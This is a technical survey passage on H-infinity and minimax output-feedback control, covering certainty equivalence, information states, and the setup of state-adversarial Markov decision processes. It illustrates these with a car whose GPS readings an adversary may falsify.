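The Kalman and H-infinity filters both run a copy of the model and correct it by the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Only the H-infinity filter depends on the cost, through the term $\gamma^{-2}Q$ in the estimation equation. If the designer doubles the weight on the car's position in $z$, the H-infinity filter's Σ rises from 1.06 to 1.34 at γ = 3, but the Kalman filter's Σ stays at 1. Doyle and colleagues explain that under random noise, the best estimate of any linear function of the state is that function of the best state estimate, so the same Kalman filter works for every such function. The worst disturbance, however, depends on the function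 being estimated, which here is the control $u^*$.

The H-infinity filter also includes the adversary's push in its prediction, whereas a Kalman filter treats the wind as averaging to zero. The term $\gamma^{-2}MP\hat x$ is the effect of the worst-case disturbance $w^*$ on the motion, calculated as if $\hat x$ were the true state. At γ = 2, it adds an outward drift of 0.289$\hat x$ to the car's predicted motion.

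The factor $(I-\gamma^{-2}\Sigma P)^{-1}$ increases the correction from each reading. For the car at γ = 2, the factor is 1.5, which raises the measurement gain from 1.155 to 1.732. Unlike in a Kalman filter, Σ is not a covariance.

All these differences disappear as γ goes to infinity, because the unlimited penalty leaves the adversary no reason to use a disturbance, and the controller becomes the LQG controller. For a finite γ above γ*, the controller above is one of many that achieve the level γ. Doyle and colleagues describe all of them by adding a free stable system $Q(s)$ with norm below γ to the formula. Setting $Q(s)$ to zero gives the controller above, known as the central controller, which is also the minimax solution of the game.

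### Comparing the car's controllers

The LQG controller has a norm of $1+\sqrt2=2.41$, which is above the level of 2 that the H-infinity design guarantees. Its worst disturbance is constant. With a crosswind of 1 metre per second and a GPS error of −0.41 metres, the car settles 2.41 metres off centre. The same disturbance moves the car 1.71 metres under the γ = 2 controller. Both controllers eventually cancel the wind exactly, but the LQG controller steers only half a metre per second for each metre of steady displacement in the readings, so the car drifts further before the steering is strong enough.

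| Controller | Measurement gain in the filter | Steering per metre of steady reading | H-infinity norm | Longest tolerable steering delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LQG | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.41 | 2.7 s |
| γ = 2 | 1.73 | 0.77 | 1.84 | 1.7 s |
| γ = 1.5 | 6.71 | 1.21 | 1.496 | 1.2 s |
| limit as γ approaches √2 | infinite | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.1 s |

The γ = 2 design has a norm of 1.84, below its guaranteed bound of 2, while the γ = 1.5 design's norm is barely below its bound. Under white noise, the γ = 2 controller's average cost is 19% higher than the LQG controller's. Such a loss of ordinary performance is known, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies it quantitatively.

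### Searching for the smallest γ

Doyle and colleagues note that $P$, Σ and the largest eigenvalue of ΣP all decrease as γ increases. If the tests succeed at one level, they therefore succeed at every higher one, so bisection can find the threshold γ*. For the car, the search starts with the interval from 1 to 2. The tests succeed at 1.5, fail at 1.25 and 1.375, succeed at 1.4375 and fail at 1.40625. Testing these five levels places γ* between 1.406 and 1.438.

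To solve the control equation at each γ, software usually forms the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}A&\gamma^{-2}M-BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}\\-Q&-A^{\mathsf T}\end{pmatrix}$$

and checks that none of its eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis. It then stacks the eigenvectors for the stable eigenvalues into an upper block $X_1$ and a lower block $X_2$, and computes $P=X_2X_1^{-1}$. The car's eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{1-1/\gamma^2}$, which become imaginary below γ = 1. The estimation equation works the same way with its own matrices.

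The program must also check that $P$ and Σ have no negative eigenvalues. For example, the unstable system $\dot x=x+u+d$, with $z=(x,u)$ and exact measurements, passes the eigenvalue test at γ = 0.8, but the formula returns $P=-2.95$. The resulting control law, $u=2.95x$, pushes the state away from zero. The closed loop's frequency response still peaks at 0.79, so the controller appears to meet the target. Doyle and colleagues describe the general case, in which the formula gives a controller that keeps this peak below γ but doesn't stabilise the system.

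Cai and colleagues replace bisection with an update that raises γ until the coupling condition holds with a margin τ. The new level is slightly above the larger of γ and $\sqrt{\rho/(1-\tau)}$, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of ΣP at the current γ. Since ρ can only fall as γ rises, one update is enough in exact arithmetic. On the car, with a margin of 10%, the update raises γ from 1.2 to about 1.91. The method is quick and safe, but this level is well above the smallest achievable level of 1.41.

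Bernhard's article contains a few misprints that anyone implementing its formulas should correct. Its theorems say the conditions are equivalent to γ ≤ γ*, but they hold for γ above γ*, as Doyle and colleagues' theorem and the car example both show. The article also treats runs of fixed length from an unknown starting state $x_0$, where the designer computes $P$ backward from the end and Σ forward from an initial value $\Sigma_0$. For these runs, it subtracts the penalty $\gamma^2x_0^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0x_0$ but should subtract $\gamma^2x_0^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0^{-1}x_0$. A perfectly known starting state has $\Sigma_0=0$, so the printed version would let the adversary pick any other starting state without penalty. Doyle and colleagues prove a lemma with the correct structure, in which the least disturbance energy that brings a system from rest to $x_0$ is a quadratic form in the inverse of the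 matrix describing how easily disturbances move the state. The printed filter gain also lacks the factor $N^{-1}$, which makes no difference if the designer has already rescaled the readings.

### How the design goes wrong

Near γ*, the matrix $I-\gamma^{-2}\Sigma P$ becomes nearly singular. The car's measurement gain rises from 1.7 at γ = 2 to 6.7 at γ = 1.5 and 87 at γ = 1.42. At such high gains, a digital implementation needs very fast sampling, and small numerical errors in ΣP change the gain a lot.

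The controller can still have a well-defined limit. As the car's gain goes to infinity, the filter follows the GPS reading more and more closely, and the controller approaches $u=-\sqrt2\,y$. This rule has a norm of exactly $\sqrt2$, and its worst amplification is the same at every frequency. Doyle and colleagues explain that if only the coupling condition fails at γ*, the designer can usually obtain the optimal controller by multiplying the equations through to remove the inverse. They expect the coupling condition to fail first in most problems, because $P$ or Σ typically grows without limit near its own threshold and violates the coupling condition before reaching it.

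An engineer may not want the optimal rule, because it passes GPS errors to the steering at 1.41 times their size however fast they vary. The LQG controller's response falls off for errors that vary faster than about 2 radians per second, and the γ = 1.5 controller's response falls off above about 7.5. Designers therefore often choose a γ somewhat above γ*.

The guarantee also covers some model errors. If an error feeds the output $z$ back into the disturbance $w$ with a gain below 1/γ, the loop stays stable. At γ = 2, for example, it would stay stable even if the camber of the road pushed the car outward at up to half its displacement per second. But a steering delay does not fit this description. It acts like a disturbance equal to the difference between the delayed and the intended steering, which can be twice as large as the steering itself when the commands alternate rapidly. The table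 shows that the longest delay the controller can tolerate falls from 2.7 seconds with LQG to 1.2 seconds with γ = 1.5. Making the controller more robust to the modelled disturbance has therefore made it less robust to an error that the designer left out of the model.

LQG isn't a safe alternative in general, because LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile to small errors in the model, as Doyle showed in 1978 and Lee and colleagues recall. It is better to put the expected errors into the model before solving the equations. The standard formulation allows this because the system matrices can include weighting filters. A filter on $w$ can, for instance, penalise rapid GPS errors more heavily than slow ones, which fits a spoofer who must avoid sudden jumps.

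Physical limits also invalidate the linear calculation. If a false reading is large enough, the controller will command more steering than the car can produce, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

### Recent extensions

Cai and colleagues apply the procedure to nonlinear aircraft by rewriting the dynamics in linear form with matrices that depend on the state. At each step they freeze the matrices at the estimated state, solve both Riccati equations, and use the resulting controller until the next update. Their main test is a simulated F-16 with twelve state variables and sensors for nine of them, all but the rotation rates.

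Solving the equations takes time, so the simulated aircraft keeps its old command until the new one is ready. In all six paired F-16 tracking runs, two specialised solvers gave smaller airspeed and pitch errors than MATLAB's standard one. In a faster quadrotor task with limited computing power, the runs with the standard solver ended early, but those with the specialised solvers finished.

The guarantee in this method is narrower than in the linear problem because it applies to each frozen model, not to the nonlinear flight. The method also keeps only the part of the disturbance that the actuators can oppose directly and the part of the performance output that the sensors measure, so the bound doesn't cover the rest. An ordinary Kalman filter supplies the estimate at which the method freezes the matrices, so an adversary that falsifies the sensors could make the method solve the Riccati equations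 for the wrong flight condition.

*Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (Xiang and Shi, 2026) extends the game to systems that jump at random between regimes, such as a stock market that alternates between bull and bear phases. The controller observes the current regime and one of two sources of random noise, while the adversary observes everything. The solution uses one set of Riccati equations for the part of the state that the controller can estimate and another for the part it can't. The switching rates link the equations for different regimes. If these equations have suitable solutions, the controller achieves the chosen level.

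In the market example, the worst-case disturbance is stronger in the bear market, and the investor trades less. Raising γ from 1 to 2 greatly weakens the worst-case disturbance but hardly changes the investor's feedback gain.

The adversary in this model changes the dynamics but cannot alter what the controller observes. The same is true in *H2/H∞ Control for Stochastic Differential Systems with Partial Observation* (Xiao, Yang and Menq, 2026), where the controller minimises its average cost while maintaining a set level of disturbance attenuation. In the paper's drone example, a Kalman-type filter handles random sensor noise, and the worst-case disturbance acts only on the drone's motion. Both designs deal with missing information, but a designer who expects falsified readings still needs a disturbance that enters $y$.

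## Bernhard's certainty-equivalence principle and its limits

The linear H-infinity controller applies the state-feedback law to a single state, $\hat x$, even though an adversary may have influenced the readings used to compute it. Bernhard's minimax certainty-equivalence principle explains why this is safe. The principle does not depend on linearity, so a designer can also try it on nonlinear systems, where it sometimes fails. *Reduced Complexity Output Feedback Nonlinear H∞ Controllers and Relation to Certainty Equivalence* (Baras and Patel, 1995) traces the idea to Peter Whittle's work on risk-sensitive control, which gives extra weight to the random outcomes with the highest control cost.

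### The procedure

Before the run, the designer solves the game in which both sides see the state. This gives the value function $V(t,x)$, which is $x^{\mathsf T}Px$ in the linear problem, and the state-feedback law $\varphi(t,x)$.

During the run, the controller considers every disturbance that could have produced the measurements so far. (An unknown starting state counts as part of the disturbance.) Each candidate disturbance leads to some current state $x(t)$ and gets the score

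$$\int_0^t\left(|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2\right)ds+V(t,x(t)).$$

The integral is the penalised cost that the disturbance has already caused, and $V$ is the worst penalised cost that can follow. The worst-case state $\hat x(t)$ is the current state of the highest-scoring candidate. If only one state attains the highest score, the controller applies $\varphi(t,\hat x(t))$.

Suppose the car's GPS reads 1 metre from the middle. The reading may be right, or the car may be 2 metres from the middle with a GPS error of −1 metre. The second explanation incurs a penalty for the error, but it can still score higher because the future payoff is larger from 2 metres.

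Many disturbances can fit the measurements and lead to the same state $x$ at time $t$, but only the one with the highest past penalised cost matters. Let $W(t,x)$ be that cost. As a function of $x$, it is the information state, and the worst-case state maximises $W(t,x)+V(t,x)$.

### The linear case

For a linear system with one state variable, the information state is a downward-opening parabola:

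$$W(t,x)=-\frac{\gamma^2(x-\check x)^2}{\Sigma}+c(t).$$

Its peak $\check x$ is the filter's estimate, and Σ is the solution of the estimation Riccati equation. The term $c(t)$ is the same for every $x$, so it has no effect on which state is worst. For the car, the peak and the constant follow

$$\dot{\check x}=u+\frac{\Sigma}{\gamma^2}\check x+\Sigma(y-\check x),\qquad \dot c=\check x^2+u^2-\gamma^2(y-\check x)^2.$$

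The future payoff is $V=Px^2$, so the worst-case state maximises

$$Px^2-\frac{\gamma^2(x-\check x)^2}{\Sigma}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat x=\frac{\check x}{1-\Sigma P/\gamma^2}.$$

This is a maximum only if the second term curves down faster than the first curves up, which requires the coupling condition $P<\gamma^2/\Sigma$. If $\Sigma P$ exceeds $\gamma^2$, no worst-case state exists.

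At γ = 2 the car has $P=\Sigma=1.155$, so $\hat x=1.5\,\check x$. Suppose the filter's estimate is 1 metre. Ignoring $c(t)$, the score is 1.155 if the car is really at 1 metre. At 1.5 metres it is 1.732, which is 2.598 for the future minus a past penalty of 0.866 for the hidden displacement. At 2 metres the score falls back to 1.155, because the penalty has grown by more than the future payoff.

The controller therefore applies $u=-1.155\,\hat x=-1.732\,\check x$. Substituting this into the filter equation gives the same controller as the Riccati formulas. With several state variables, $\hat x=(I-\gamma^{-2}\Sigma P)^{-1}\check x$, which is why the linear controller's measurement gain contains an inverse matrix.

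### Why a unique maximum is enough

Let $G(t)$ be the highest score at time $t$. Since $V$ is never negative, $G(t)$ is at least the payoff the adversary has actually collected. The initial value $G(0)$ is what the adversary could secure even against a controller that saw the exact state. So if $G$ never increases, the controller does as well as any controller could.

Two things can change $G$. New measurements rule out some of the candidate disturbances, which can only lower the maximum, and the score of each remaining candidate changes at the rate $|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2+dV/dt$. If the maximum is unique, the rate of change of $G$ depends only on the score's rate of change at $\hat x$. The action $\varphi(t,\hat x)$ keeps that rate at or below zero for every disturbance because it is the optimal state-feedback action at $\hat x$. If two states tie for the maximum, one action has to keep the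 rate at or below zero at both, but the state-feedback law may prescribe a different action for each.

For the car at γ = 2, substituting the filter equations gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=-4\,(y-\hat x)^2.$$

If the car starts at rest in the middle, then $G(0)=0$, so the payoff never rises above zero and the design achieves its attenuation level. The adversary can keep $G$ from falling only by making the GPS read exactly $\hat x$.

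Bernhard shows that the theory requires three properties of the measurements rather than a particular sensor equation: they never rule out the true disturbance, what they rule out depends only on the past, and a disturbance once ruled out stays ruled out. Altered measurements have these properties as long as the model allows for the alteration. If an adversary can produce errors that the model excludes, the controller may discard the true state.

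### Updating the information state

In discrete time, the controller can update the information state from one step to the next. Let the system be $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$ with measurement $y_t=h(x_t,w_t)$. Then

$$W_{t+1}(x)=\max_{\xi,\,w}\left\{W_t(\xi)+|z_t|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2\;:\;f(\xi,u_t,w)=x,\;\;h(\xi,w)=y_t\right\}.$$

For each candidate new state $x$, the controller finds the previous state $\xi$ and disturbance $w$ with the highest total among the pairs that lead to $x$ and are consistent with the reading. If no such pair exists, $W_{t+1}(x)=-\infty$, so the system can't be in $x$. James and Baras stress that the theory has to allow these infinite values because they carry essential information.

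The update is simplest when the adversary's errors are bounded but not penalized, and the objective includes only a terminal cost. The information state is then zero for states consistent with the readings and minus infinity for all others. Suppose a parked car's GPS can be wrong by up to half a metre. A reading of 1.2 metres places the car between 0.7 and 1.7, and a second reading of 0.4 places it between −0.1 and 0.9. Together, the readings place it between 0.7 and 0.9.

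With a running cost, $W$ also includes the cost the system would already have incurred under each explanation, so the peak of $W$ may not be a good estimate of the system's state. James and Baras accept this because the controller must account for which states would be costly as well as which are plausible.

### Expected value and feared value

Bernhard shows that the feared value, $\mathbb{F}J=\max_w[J(w)+c(w)]$, follows the same rules as the expected value. Replacing addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition turns a formula of probability theory into its minimax counterpart.

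| Stochastic control | Minimax control |
| --- | --- |
| A probability density integrates to 1 | A cost density $c$ has a maximum of 0 |
| An impossible event has probability 0 | An impossible event has cost −∞ |
| Probabilities of independent events multiply | Costs of independent events add |
| $P(A\cap B)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$ | $K(A\cap B)=K(A\mid B)+K(B)$ |
| The state has a conditional probability given the measurements | The state has a conditional cost, $W_t(x)-\max_\xi W_t(\xi)$ |

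Here $K(A)$ is the largest value of $c$ on the set $A$. The feared value is linear in this algebra, meaning that the feared value of the pointwise maximum of two functions is the larger of their feared values, and adding a constant to a function adds the same constant to its feared value.

Conditioning works much like Bayes' rule. Suppose a car may be 0, 1 or 2 metres from the middle, with costs of 0, −1 and −4, and that a GPS error of $e$ metres has cost $-e^2$. If the GPS reads 2 metres, the total costs for the three positions are −4, −2 and −4. Subtracting the largest total from each gives conditional costs of −2, 0 and −2, so the most plausible position is 1 metre. If the future cost is the squared distance from the middle, adding it to the conditional costs gives −2, 1 and 2. The feared value is the largest of these, 2, and the worst-case state is the position where it occurs, 2 metres.

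Following this parallel, Bernhard suggests treating the weights in the criterion, on which the H-infinity filter depends, as the counterpart of the normal distributions in LQG, which also enter the Kalman filter. Researchers had seen the H-infinity filter's dependence on the cost as a sign that minimax control separates estimation from control less cleanly than LQG control does. Bernhard regards LQG as the exception, because a quadratic running cost leaves its filter unchanged. If the designer of a linear H-infinity controller puts no running cost on the state, the term $\gamma^{-2}Q$ disappears from the estimation equation. The peak $\check x$ is then exactly the Kalman estimate, though $\hat x$ still differs from it.

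In his 2015 encyclopaedia article, Bernhard suggests that this algebra may best explain why H-infinity control and LQG look so alike. He adds that nobody had yet written the complete theory from that perspective.

### Bernhard's 1996 theorem

The parallel leads to a discrete-time theorem about when the state-feedback solution is good enough for a controller with partial information. Bernhard assumes that the payoff depends only on the final state. This loses no generality, because an extra state variable can accumulate any running cost. Let $q_t(x)$ be the conditional cost of state $x$, and let

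$$S_t(x,u)=\mathbb{F}_w\,V_{t+1}\big(f_t(x,u,w)\big)+q_t(x).$$

The first term is the worst-case future cost if the state is $x$ and the controller applies $u$ now, then observes the exact state from the next step on. Adding $q_t(x)$ gives less weight to states that fit the measurements poorly.

For any $S$, the minimum over $u$ of the maximum over $x$ is at least as large as the maximum over $x$ of the minimum over $u$, since a controller that acts after seeing the state has an advantage. The theorem requires this gap to depend only on time. There must be numbers $R_t$, with $R_T=0$ at the end of the run, such that

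$$\min_u\max_x S_t(x,u)+R_{t+1}=\max_x\min_u S_t(x,u)+R_t$$

for every possible history of controls and disturbances. The optimal controller then picks the $u$ that minimises $\max_x S_t(x,u)$.

The proof works backward from the final time. Suppose that from step $t+1$ on, the optimal payoff is the highest value of $V_{t+1}(x)+q_{t+1}(x)$ plus $R_{t+1}$. At step $t$ the controller minimises over $u$, after which the adversary maximises first over the next measurement and then over the next states that fit it. Every pair of a current state and a disturbance produces some measurement, so these two maximisations amount to one over all such pairs. The optimal payoff at step $t$ is therefore

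$$\min_u\max_x S_t(x,u)+R_{t+1}.$$

The theorem's condition lets us swap the minimum and the maximum and replace $R_{t+1}$ with $R_t$. The inner minimum over $u$ then turns the future cost into $V_t(x)$, by the definition of $V_t$ in the state-feedback game. The result is the maximum of $V_t(x)+q_t(x)$ over $x$, plus $R_t$, which has the same form as the assumption at step $t+1$.

Under the theorem, the optimal action can still differ from the state-feedback action at the worst-case state. Full certainty equivalence holds if $S$ is convex in $u$ and concave in $x$ (with the usual technical conditions for a saddle point). The gap is then zero, and the same $u$ is optimal in both orders of minimization and maximization. In the linear problem, $S$ is concave in $x$ if the penalty for departing from $\check x$ grows faster than the future cost, as the coupling condition requires.

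The stochastic version of the theorem replaces the maximum over $x$ with an integral. It therefore requires the average cost of acting with full knowledge of $x$ to differ from the cost of the best single action by an amount that depends only on time. Bernhard considers this condition less realistic than the minimax one.

Direct proofs, like the argument about $G$ above, do not use the dynamic programming of information states. Bernhard's *Sketch of a theory of nonlinear partial information Min-Max control* compares the two approaches. The information-state approach gave a less powerful condition than the direct one in continuous time, but a more powerful one in discrete time.

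### How the principle fails

Suppose the measurements leave two possibilities, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, with equal conditional costs. The controller acts once, and the cost is $(x+u)^2$. A controller that saw the state would choose $u=-x$ and incur no cost, so $V=0$ at both states and they tie for the worst case. If the controller picks $x=1$ as the worst-case state, it chooses $u=-1$, and the cost is 4 if the state is $-1$. Choosing $u=0$ gives a cost of 1 in either state.

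In this example, the maximum over $x$ of the minimum over $u$ is 0, and the minimum over $u$ of the maximum over $x$ is 1. Certainty equivalence fails, but Bernhard's theorem can still apply. If the gap between these two values is 1 for every history, $R_t$ absorbs it, and minimising the worst conditional cost correctly gives $u=0$.

The theorem no longer applies if the controller can influence what it learns. Suppose the controller can first take an exact reading of $x$ at a cost of 0.5. $V$ is computed as if the controller will see the state at the next step anyway, so under $V$ the reading only adds 0.5 to the cost. A controller that minimises $\max_x S$ therefore declines the reading and incurs a cost of 1, although taking it would have reduced the total to 0.5. The theorem's condition fails because the gap at the final step depends on the history, being 0 if the controller took the reading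 and 1 if it did not.

A cap on the adversary's errors can also break certainty equivalence, even for a linear system. Suppose a car's GPS reads its position as 0.2 metres and may be wrong by up to 1 metre, so the true position $x$ is between −0.8 and 1.2. The controller acts once, with cost $(x+u)^2+u^2$. If it knew $x$ exactly, it would choose $u=-x/2$, and the cost would be $V=x^2/2$, which is largest at $x=1.2$. Certainty equivalence uses this worst-case state and chooses $u=-0.6$, but the cost is then 2.32 if the car is really at −0.8. The best choice is $u=-0.2$, which has a worst-case cost of 1.04.

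Here the worst-case state is unique, but this isn't enough in discrete time. One action lasts for a whole step, so states other than $\hat x$ can become the worst. If the GPS error instead has an H-infinity penalty with γ = 2, then

$$S(x,u)=(x+u)^2+u^2-4(x-0.2)^2,$$

which is concave in $x$. The worst-case state is now 0.229, and the state-feedback law gives $u=-0.114$, which is also the exact minimax action. The penalty keeps the worst case close to the reading, whereas the cap lets the adversary move the car to either end of the interval for free. I would therefore not expect the simple linear recipe to carry over to SA-MDPs, whose adversaries have caps.

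James (1994), in *On the certainty equivalence principle and the optimal control*, gives examples of games in which the certainty-equivalence controller is optimal and of games in which it is not. He points out that the information state can still determine the optimal controller when certainty equivalence fails.

### Controlling the whole information state

James and Baras treat the information state itself as the state of a new system. The controller knows this state exactly, because it can compute it from the measurements and its own past actions. In the new game, the controller chooses $u$ and the adversary chooses the next measurement $y$. Write $W^+$ for the updated information state. The designer looks for a function $\mathcal V$ that satisfies

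$$\mathcal V(W)\ge\min_u\max_y\mathcal V(W^+),\qquad \mathcal V(W)\ge\max_x W(x).$$

The first inequality means that some action keeps $\mathcal V$ from rising, whatever the next measurement is. The second makes $\mathcal V$ an upper bound on the payoff so far. If $\mathcal V$ is zero at a suitable starting information state, the controller that picks the minimising $u$ achieves the attenuation level γ.

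In the example with the optional reading, the smallest such $\mathcal V$ adds 1 for the future when both states remain possible and 0 when only one does. The controller takes the reading because doing so lowers the total from 1 to 0.5.

These conditions are necessary and sufficient, apart from some extra assumptions that James and Baras need to prove stability. If any output-feedback controller solves the problem, one that acts on the information state does too. Their generalisation of the coupling condition requires the information state to stay among the functions for which $\mathcal V$ is finite. In the linear case, this means $W+V$ must have a finite maximum.

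Computation is difficult because the information state $W$ is a function of $x$, and $\mathcal V$ is a function of that function. For a system with two state variables and 100 grid points for each, $W$ is a list of 10,000 numbers and $\mathcal V$ is a function of 10,000 variables. The simulated F-16 has twelve state variables, so even ten grid points per variable would require a trillion numbers for $W$ alone.

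In continuous time, the information state follows a partial differential equation, and $\mathcal V$ satisfies another one over an infinite-dimensional space. James and Baras expect that smooth solutions generally don't exist. In *Partially Observed Differential Games, Infinite Dimensional HJI Equations, and Nonlinear H∞ Control*, they use viscosity solutions, which are generalised solutions that don't have to be differentiable, and prove that the game's value function is a viscosity solution.

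When certainty equivalence holds, $\mathcal V(W)$ is the maximum over $x$ of $W(x)+V(x)$. The designer then needs only $V$, an ordinary function of the state, and can skip the second infinite-dimensional calculation. The controller must still update $W$ during the run.

### Cheaper controllers that give up optimality

A designer who can't compute $\mathcal V$ may still be able to guarantee a chosen γ. Baras and Patel replace the state-feedback value $V$ with some other function $\bar V(x)$ that is zero at the origin and nowhere negative. They require

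$$\max_x\left[W(x)+\bar V(x)\right]\ge\min_u\max_{x,w}\left[W(x)+|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2+\bar V(f(x,u,w))\right]$$

for every information state that can arise. If this holds, the minimising $u$ achieves the level γ, and the system settles to its equilibrium when there is no disturbance. A larger $\bar V$ can leave room for the controller's uncertainty about the state, but it also raises the right-hand side, so a designer can't simply add a large safety margin. The method does not include a general way to find $\bar V$.

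If the condition holds with equality for $\bar V=V$, the resulting certainty-equivalence controller is optimal. Baras and Patel also prove that if the optimal payoff has the form $\max_x[W(x)+\bar V(x)]$ for every information state, then $\bar V$ must equal $V$. When certainty equivalence fails, the designer therefore cannot recover the exact optimum by replacing $V$ with another function of a single state.

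Suzuki, Isidori and Tarn (1995), in *H∞ Control of Nonlinear Systems with Sampled Measurement*, avoid the information state by choosing the form of the filter in advance. Their filter runs a copy of the nonlinear model, with the worst-case disturbance and the control computed at the current estimate. At each sampling time, it corrects the estimate by the difference between the actual and predicted readings, multiplied by a gain from a Riccati equation for the linearised system. The controller needs no more state variables than the system has, but its guarantee is local, covering only disturbances that keep the system and the filter near equilibrium. A large false reading can push them outside that region. The conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so a controller may exist even when they fail.

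Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) study the corresponding problem with random noise in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*. They let the designer feed any state estimate into the state-feedback law of a nonlinear system, and bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimum. Their bounds don't cover an adversary that adapts to the policy.

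### More than one worst-case state

When several disturbances attain the highest score but follow the same path through the state space, the controller still has a single state to act on. Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard (1993), in *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games*, extend certainty equivalence to this case. They also define a generalised certainty equivalence for problems in which the worst-case path is not unique. The resulting controllers keep the adversary's payoff bounded, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality. For a large class of games, both kinds of controller include a filter that resembles a Kalman filter, except that it is infinite-dimensional and its gain depends on its own current state.

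Control theorists have studied the case of exactly two worst-case states in more detail and found necessary and sufficient conditions. They use an equation that involves two states at once instead of a value function of one state. The example with $x=\pm1$ shows why a pair is needed. The best action for either state alone is −1 or 1, but the best action for the pair is 0, and no function of a single state contains that information.

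### Information states that fit in a few numbers

The infinite-dimensional information state is manageable if a few numbers describe it completely. In the linear problem, these are $\check x$, Σ and $c(t)$. Kjellqvist (2024), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, finds another class of problems with this property, in which only a limited number of states are consistent with any single measurement.

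His main example amounts to a car whose sensor shows the distance from the middle but not the side:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad y_t=|x_t|.$$

After each reading the state is either $y_t$ or $-y_t$, so two numbers are enough. Let $r_t^+$ be the highest past penalised cost if the car is on the positive side, and $r_t^-$ the same for the negative side. They follow

$$r_{t+1}^{\pm}=y_t^2+u_t^2+\max\left\{r_t^+-\gamma^2(\pm y_{t+1}-u_t-y_t)^2,\;\;r_t^--\gamma^2(\pm y_{t+1}-u_t+y_t)^2\right\}.$$

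(The version in the paper's introduction has a misprint that also multiplies the old $r$ values by γ². The general update later in the paper gives the formula above.)

Kjellqvist's controller acts as if the car is on the side with the larger $r$ and steers back by 0.7 times the distance. Suppose the car starts at −1 with no wind, and the controller starts with the wrong estimate, +1. The controller steers by −0.7, and the reading rises to 1.7. With γ = 4, $r^-$ is now 1.49, but $r^+$ is −29.87 because a car on the positive side would have needed a gust of 1.4 metres to produce this reading. The controller switches to the negative side and steers by 1.19, which moves the car to −0.51.

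Guessing was a mistake in the one-step example with $x=\pm1$. Here a wrong guess also provides information, because the next reading reveals which side the car is on. But the closer the controller brings the car to zero, the less information it has about the side, and a reading of exactly zero erases that information completely. A controller that minimises only the current cost $x_t^2+u_t^2$ never steers, so it does not stabilise the car.

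To prove that his controller works, Kjellqvist bounds the optimal payoff by the largest of three expressions:

$$1.7y^2+r^+,\qquad 1.7y^2+r^-,\qquad 7y^2+\tfrac12(r^++r^-).$$

The last one matters most when the two sides are about equally plausible. He shows that the largest of the three cannot rise under his controller, whatever the wind does. This gives

$$\sum_t(x_t^2+u_t^2)\le16\sum_t w_t^2+7x_0^2,$$

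so the attenuation level is at most 4. The controller is not optimal, but no method for linear systems offers an obvious alternative. Steering by a fixed multiple of the reading cannot stabilise the car, and Kjellqvist conjectures that no finite-dimensional linear controller with constant coefficients can.

This class excludes sensors with continuous errors, such as a GPS that an adversary can shift by any amount, because infinitely many states would fit each reading. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2024) allows such errors for linear systems. Before the run, the adversary picks the true system from a finite list of linear models. It also chooses the disturbance and the sensor errors.

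The controller runs one H-infinity filter for each model. Under each model the information state is a parabola, as it was for the car, so the controller needs only the filter's estimate and the height of the peak. With a single model this height, $c(t)$ above, does not affect the action. With several models, each height combines how well its model explains the readings with the cost the system would already have incurred under that model. The controller can therefore compare the models without storing the whole history.

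The remaining game is hard to solve exactly, so Kjellqvist and Rantzer use an approximation. Every few steps, their controller selects the model with the highest peak and applies the feedback gains designed for it. If a set of matrix inequalities has a solution, this controller has a guaranteed attenuation level whichever model is true.

The test case is a pair of unstable systems that at first respond almost identically. A single unit push moves the output of either system to about 1. The output then grows slowly in one system, while in the other it shrinks and changes sign after about 50 steps. The same controller stabilises both systems.

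McEneaney's *A Class of Tractable Partially Observed Discrete Stochastic Games* considers games with random transitions and an opponent who can influence the observations. He applies it to military air operations, where an aircraft may learn about air defences by flying near them if the defenders switch on their radars. The opponent knows the true state, but the controller has only a probability distribution over a finite set of states. The information state therefore assigns each distribution the cost the opponent would have had to incur to make that distribution, possibly a misleading one, the correct conclusion from the observations.

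This is normally a function over infinitely many distributions. McEneaney shows that it stays finite-dimensional if the payoff depends only on the final state and the initial distribution is either known or has a linear cost. With a known initial distribution, only finitely many distributions are possible at any time, but their number can grow quickly because the opponent may act differently in each state. With three states and two opponent actions, the opponent can assign actions to states in eight ways at each step, which could produce up to 32,768 distributions after five steps. To choose an action, McEneaney applies certainty equivalence to the worst-case distribution instead of a worst-case state, but he notes that control theorists have proved the principle only for a limited class of problems.

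## Setting up the state-adversarial Markov decision process

The controllers in the previous section keep a record of past measurements, such as a state estimate or an information state. When Zhang and colleagues defined the SA-MDP in 2020, they started with policies that choose each action from the latest observation alone. For a system with finitely many states, a designer can compute exactly how well such a policy performs against its worst adversary. But Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state.

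### The model

An SA-MDP is a 6-tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,B,R,p,\beta)$. It has the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, plus the perturbation sets $B(s)$. Each step runs as follows:

1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and reports a state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
2. The policy sees only the report and draws an action $a$ from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$.
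3. The system moves from the true state $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, and the policy earns $R(s,a,s')$.

The adversary can do harm only by changing the policy's action. If the policy responds the same way to every report in $B(s)$, the adversary has no effect in state $s$.

In a simple example, the system has two states, each equally likely at every step whatever the policy does. The policy chooses between two actions and earns 1 if its action has the same number as the state, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may report either state, and the discount factor is β = 0.9. Without an adversary, a policy that matches its action to the observed state earns 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces this policy's return to 0.

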